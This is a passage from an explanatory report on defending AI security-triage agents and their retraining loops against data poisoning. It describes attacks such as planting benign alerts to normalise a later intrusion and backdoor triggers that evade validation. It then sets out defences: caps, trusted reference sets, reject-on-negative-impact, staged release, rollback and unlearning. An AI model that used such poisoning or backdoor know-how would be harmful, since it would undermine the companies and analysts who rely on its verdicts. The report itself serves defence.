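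The labels on the escalated alerts are not fully independent, but they are good enough for training because false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts in Bono's phishing trial. A test set needs blind labels, so the company could reserve the audits from alternate days for testing and mix some escalated alerts into those audits.

### Limiting each contributor

The cap on the laptop guards against someone who triggers many harmless alerts to make a later attack look routine. Sorting by label would not stop this, because all 30 labels are correct.

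A cap should limit the number of records as well as their share of the data. In the experiments with dishonest votes and planted traces, the attacks' success depended more on the number of malicious records than on their share. In a dataset of 100,000 records, a cap of one per cent would allow 1,000, ten times as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a customer-service agent.

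For the same reason, NSA's suggestion to outnumber a few poisoned examples by adding harmless data seems doubtful. Its advice on data collected from the web is more promising. A developer could trust an image's caption only if it appears with that image on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. An attacker with enough websites or accounts can still get around this rule.

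A cap also distorts the data by design. The laptop raised 30 false alarms, but the cap leaves out 20 of them. Counting each of the other ten three times would restore the influence the cap removed. A strict cap may also exclude records from a specialist who handles most cases of a rare kind. Having someone review the records above the cap would recover some of this loss.

### Comparing a batch with trusted records

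A trusted reference set is a collection of records whose inputs and labels the company has checked itself. Comparing a new batch with it can reveal problems that no single record shows. Suppose blind audits have shown that about 5% of logins with a certain warning sign are attacks. If a new batch contains 200 such logins, all labelled "benign", there is probably a fault in the labels or in how the records were selected, because this would happen by chance less than once in 25,000 times.

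The NSA recommends searching the data for anomalies and near-duplicates and cleaning it before every training run. Removing near-duplicates resembles the limit on near-copies that Yang and colleagues proposed for malware data. The NSA also suggests that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be natural drift, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can avoid abrupt changes, and an agent that has missed six attacks a day since its release will show no change.

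This step can delay the most useful new records. The first examples of a new attack will look unlike anything in the reference set, so the company should send unusual records to a person instead of deleting them. It also has to keep adding newly audited cases to the set, which takes analysts' time.

### Rejecting records that make a trial model worse

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact". It measures what each new email does to a small trial filter:

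1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for validation at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation emails each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for five random draws, and reject the new email if it makes the results significantly worse on average.

The training set is tiny so that one email can have a visible effect. Among 10,000 emails, its effect would be too small to measure.

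In preliminary tests, the defence rejected every email from seven versions of the dictionary attack and none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Adding an attack email to the training data made the filter misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the about 25 legitimate emails in the 50-email validation set. Ordinary spam never added more than 4.4, so any cut-off between those figures separates the two groups. An attacker might get below the cut-off by sending shorter emails, but the attack would then need more of them.

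The defence failed against emails aimed at one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The validation mail might not contain anything like that bid, so testing on it may not reveal the damage.

A backdoor can escape in the same way if the validation data doesn't contain its trigger. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the measured result was slightly better with the poisoned data than without it. The difference may be due to chance, but a rule that rejects only data with a negative impact would have admitted the whole set. Nelson and colleagues did not test this kind of poison.

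The defence can also backfire when the validation labels are wrong. Suppose the validation file labels logins with stolen session cookies "benign", as the agent did. The company will then reject correctly labelled examples of this attack, because they lower the trial model's score, and accept mislabelled ones, because they raise it. The validation data should therefore come from the trusted reference set.

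Training a few extra filters for each email takes little compute when the filter only counts words. Doing the same for every trace of a language-model agent would take far too much, so a company would have to test records in groups, for instance by source.

Nelson and colleagues also tried accepting all the mail and recalculating the filter's thresholds. This stopped the filter from classifying any legitimate email as spam, but it put almost all real spam in the "unsure" category, even when attack emails were only 1% of the mail.

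### Learning which reviewers to trust

Some wrong labels come from people who are careless or confused. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, simulated a document classifier that learns from the corrections of five users. Each document goes to only one user, so the classifier cannot take a majority vote. It instead gives each user *i* a trust score:

*T*(*i*) = (labels on which the user and the classifier agree) / (labels the user has given)

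The classifier then trains only on feedback from users whose score is above a limit. One version used a fixed limit of 0.3, and another used the group's average score.

A single user who answered at random barely affected the classifier. When four of the five users answered at random, the fixed limit clearly helped on a collection of news articles but made little difference on one of newsgroup emails. One user who consistently confused certain categories did much more damage than one who answered at random. On the news articles, filtering by the average worked as well as knowing in advance which user was confused.

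On the emails, filtering by the average occasionally did worse than trusting everyone. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early mistakes made it disagree with reliable users, and that the filter then kept treating those users as unreliable.

This would be a serious flaw in triage, where the most valuable feedback is a correction. Suppose two analysts each review 100 closed alerts. One approves every verdict, and the other investigates and finds one missed attack. Their trust scores are 100% and 99%, so the average is 99.5%, and the system ignores the analyst who found the attack because that analyst's score is below average.

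A company could avoid this by scoring reviewers on planted cases with known answers, but accurate scores take time. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, the standard error of their score is still 8 percentage points after 25 cases. The scores also need regular updates, because a reliable reviewer can become careless or lose control of their account.

### Testing and releasing the new model

Some problems appear only after training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that even harmless examples can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so the company has to test the new model even if every record passed the gate. It should compare the new model with the current one on independent labels, including those from recent audits and planted attacks. Labels used for these tests are unavailable for training, and the tests cannot reveal a backdoor unless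 someone tries the trigger.

A staged release limits the harm from anything the tests miss. The new version can first run beside the old one without acting, then handle a small share of real cases. Suppose it receives 5% of alerts for a month, or 1,500 alerts with 30 attacks among them. If it catches 40% of attacks instead of the old version's 70%, it will miss 18. In a full release, it would miss 360 that month, compared with 180 for the old version.

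But the usual audit, which checks one closed alert in nine, would probably not reveal the problem. It would find about two of the 18 missed attacks, and the company would expect to find one even at the old recall. Analysts should check every alert the new version closes during the trial, which is manageable at about 45 a day. The drawback is that the new version, which may well be better, is not used on the other 95% of alerts for another month.

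ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, similarly recommends that organisations expand an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reduce them again if the agent fails. It wrote this guidance with agencies from four other countries.

### Returning to a clean model

If bad records enter a training run, the company should first go back to the last version of the system it has reason to trust. This protects new cases while the company investigates. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions for this purpose.

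The company then has to find the affected records. It can start from one known bad record and follow the provenance links to the summaries, skills and training sets that drew on that record. It should also reopen cases that the faulty version decided, because that version may have let through an attacker who is still in the network.

Suppose a company retrains every month and discovers in July that a poisoned batch entered training in March. Every version since March is suspect, so retraining should start from the February checkpoint. The company will want to use the records it has collected since then, but the suspect versions made many of the decisions in them. It can still use labels from blind audits, but not verdicts or traces from the suspect versions, or skills based on those traces.

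Retraining works only if the company has removed all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that any poison left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model. If the company cannot identify every bad record, excluding everything from the suspect source or period is safer, even if that discards much good data. Training the poisoned model further on clean records is unreliable because backdoors often survive it.

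### Trying to unlearn the poison

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a company may not have kept a clean checkpoint. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as the model you would get by training from scratch without those examples. Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and it became more important when privacy laws let people demand that their data be deleted. Researchers have since used it against data poisoning.

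Removing poisoned data is harder than deleting a customer's data, because the victim of an attack may have found only some of the poisoned records, while a company knows which records belong to the customer. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for partly identified poison, and report that it removes poison better than the method it builds on and reduces the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

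Knowing all the poisoned examples does not guarantee successful unlearning either. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an image classifier and gave them the full list of poisoned images. The results still varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. In one test, where the attacker had mislabeled images, a method called PGU preserved the classifier's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 images but not when it had to remove 5,000.

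It is hard to say how well such methods would work on an agent. A tester can easily check whether an image classifier still gives the wrong label, but an agent's backdoor may involve a long series of actions, and testers cannot confirm that it is gone unless they know the trigger. The survey of fine-tuning security also found that a defence designed for one phase of training rarely works against attacks from another. Unlearning may be a useful temporary repair, but retraining from a clean checkpoint is safer because the new model never sees the removed records.

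### Legal duties and official advice

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or minimize the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A separate paragraph requires measures for all high-risk systems, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not prescribe particular methods, such as holds or contributor caps.

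The scope of the rule on feedback loops is unclear. Elastic's arrangement fits the wording closely, because its agents' past verdicts become input for later decisions. A model that stays fixed between monthly releases arguably does not "continue to learn", even though each release learns from the previous one's records. That reading would exempt much of the retraining that causes these loops, so regulators may not accept it.

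Many of the agents that sort alerts and payments may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, which can cover a payment company's fraud model.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent already in use that learns from its own records may therefore have to comply sooner if routine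 retraining counts as a significant change in design.

NSA's 2025 guidance, by contrast, is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages operators to review it. The FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the guidance. It recommends retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and protecting that feedback as carefully as the original training data. It also recommends a cryptographically signed database that preserves every change. If the database fails a check before a training run, the company should stop the run and look for alterations.

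That guidance does not appear to have been revised. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partners released a separate document, also voluntary, called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which contains the advice on phased release and on keeping earlier versions. It recommends denying agents write access to logs, which would stop them from altering the evidence of what they did, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Closing security alerts hardly fits that description, so a company that followed the advice strictly would not let an agent close them without human approval.
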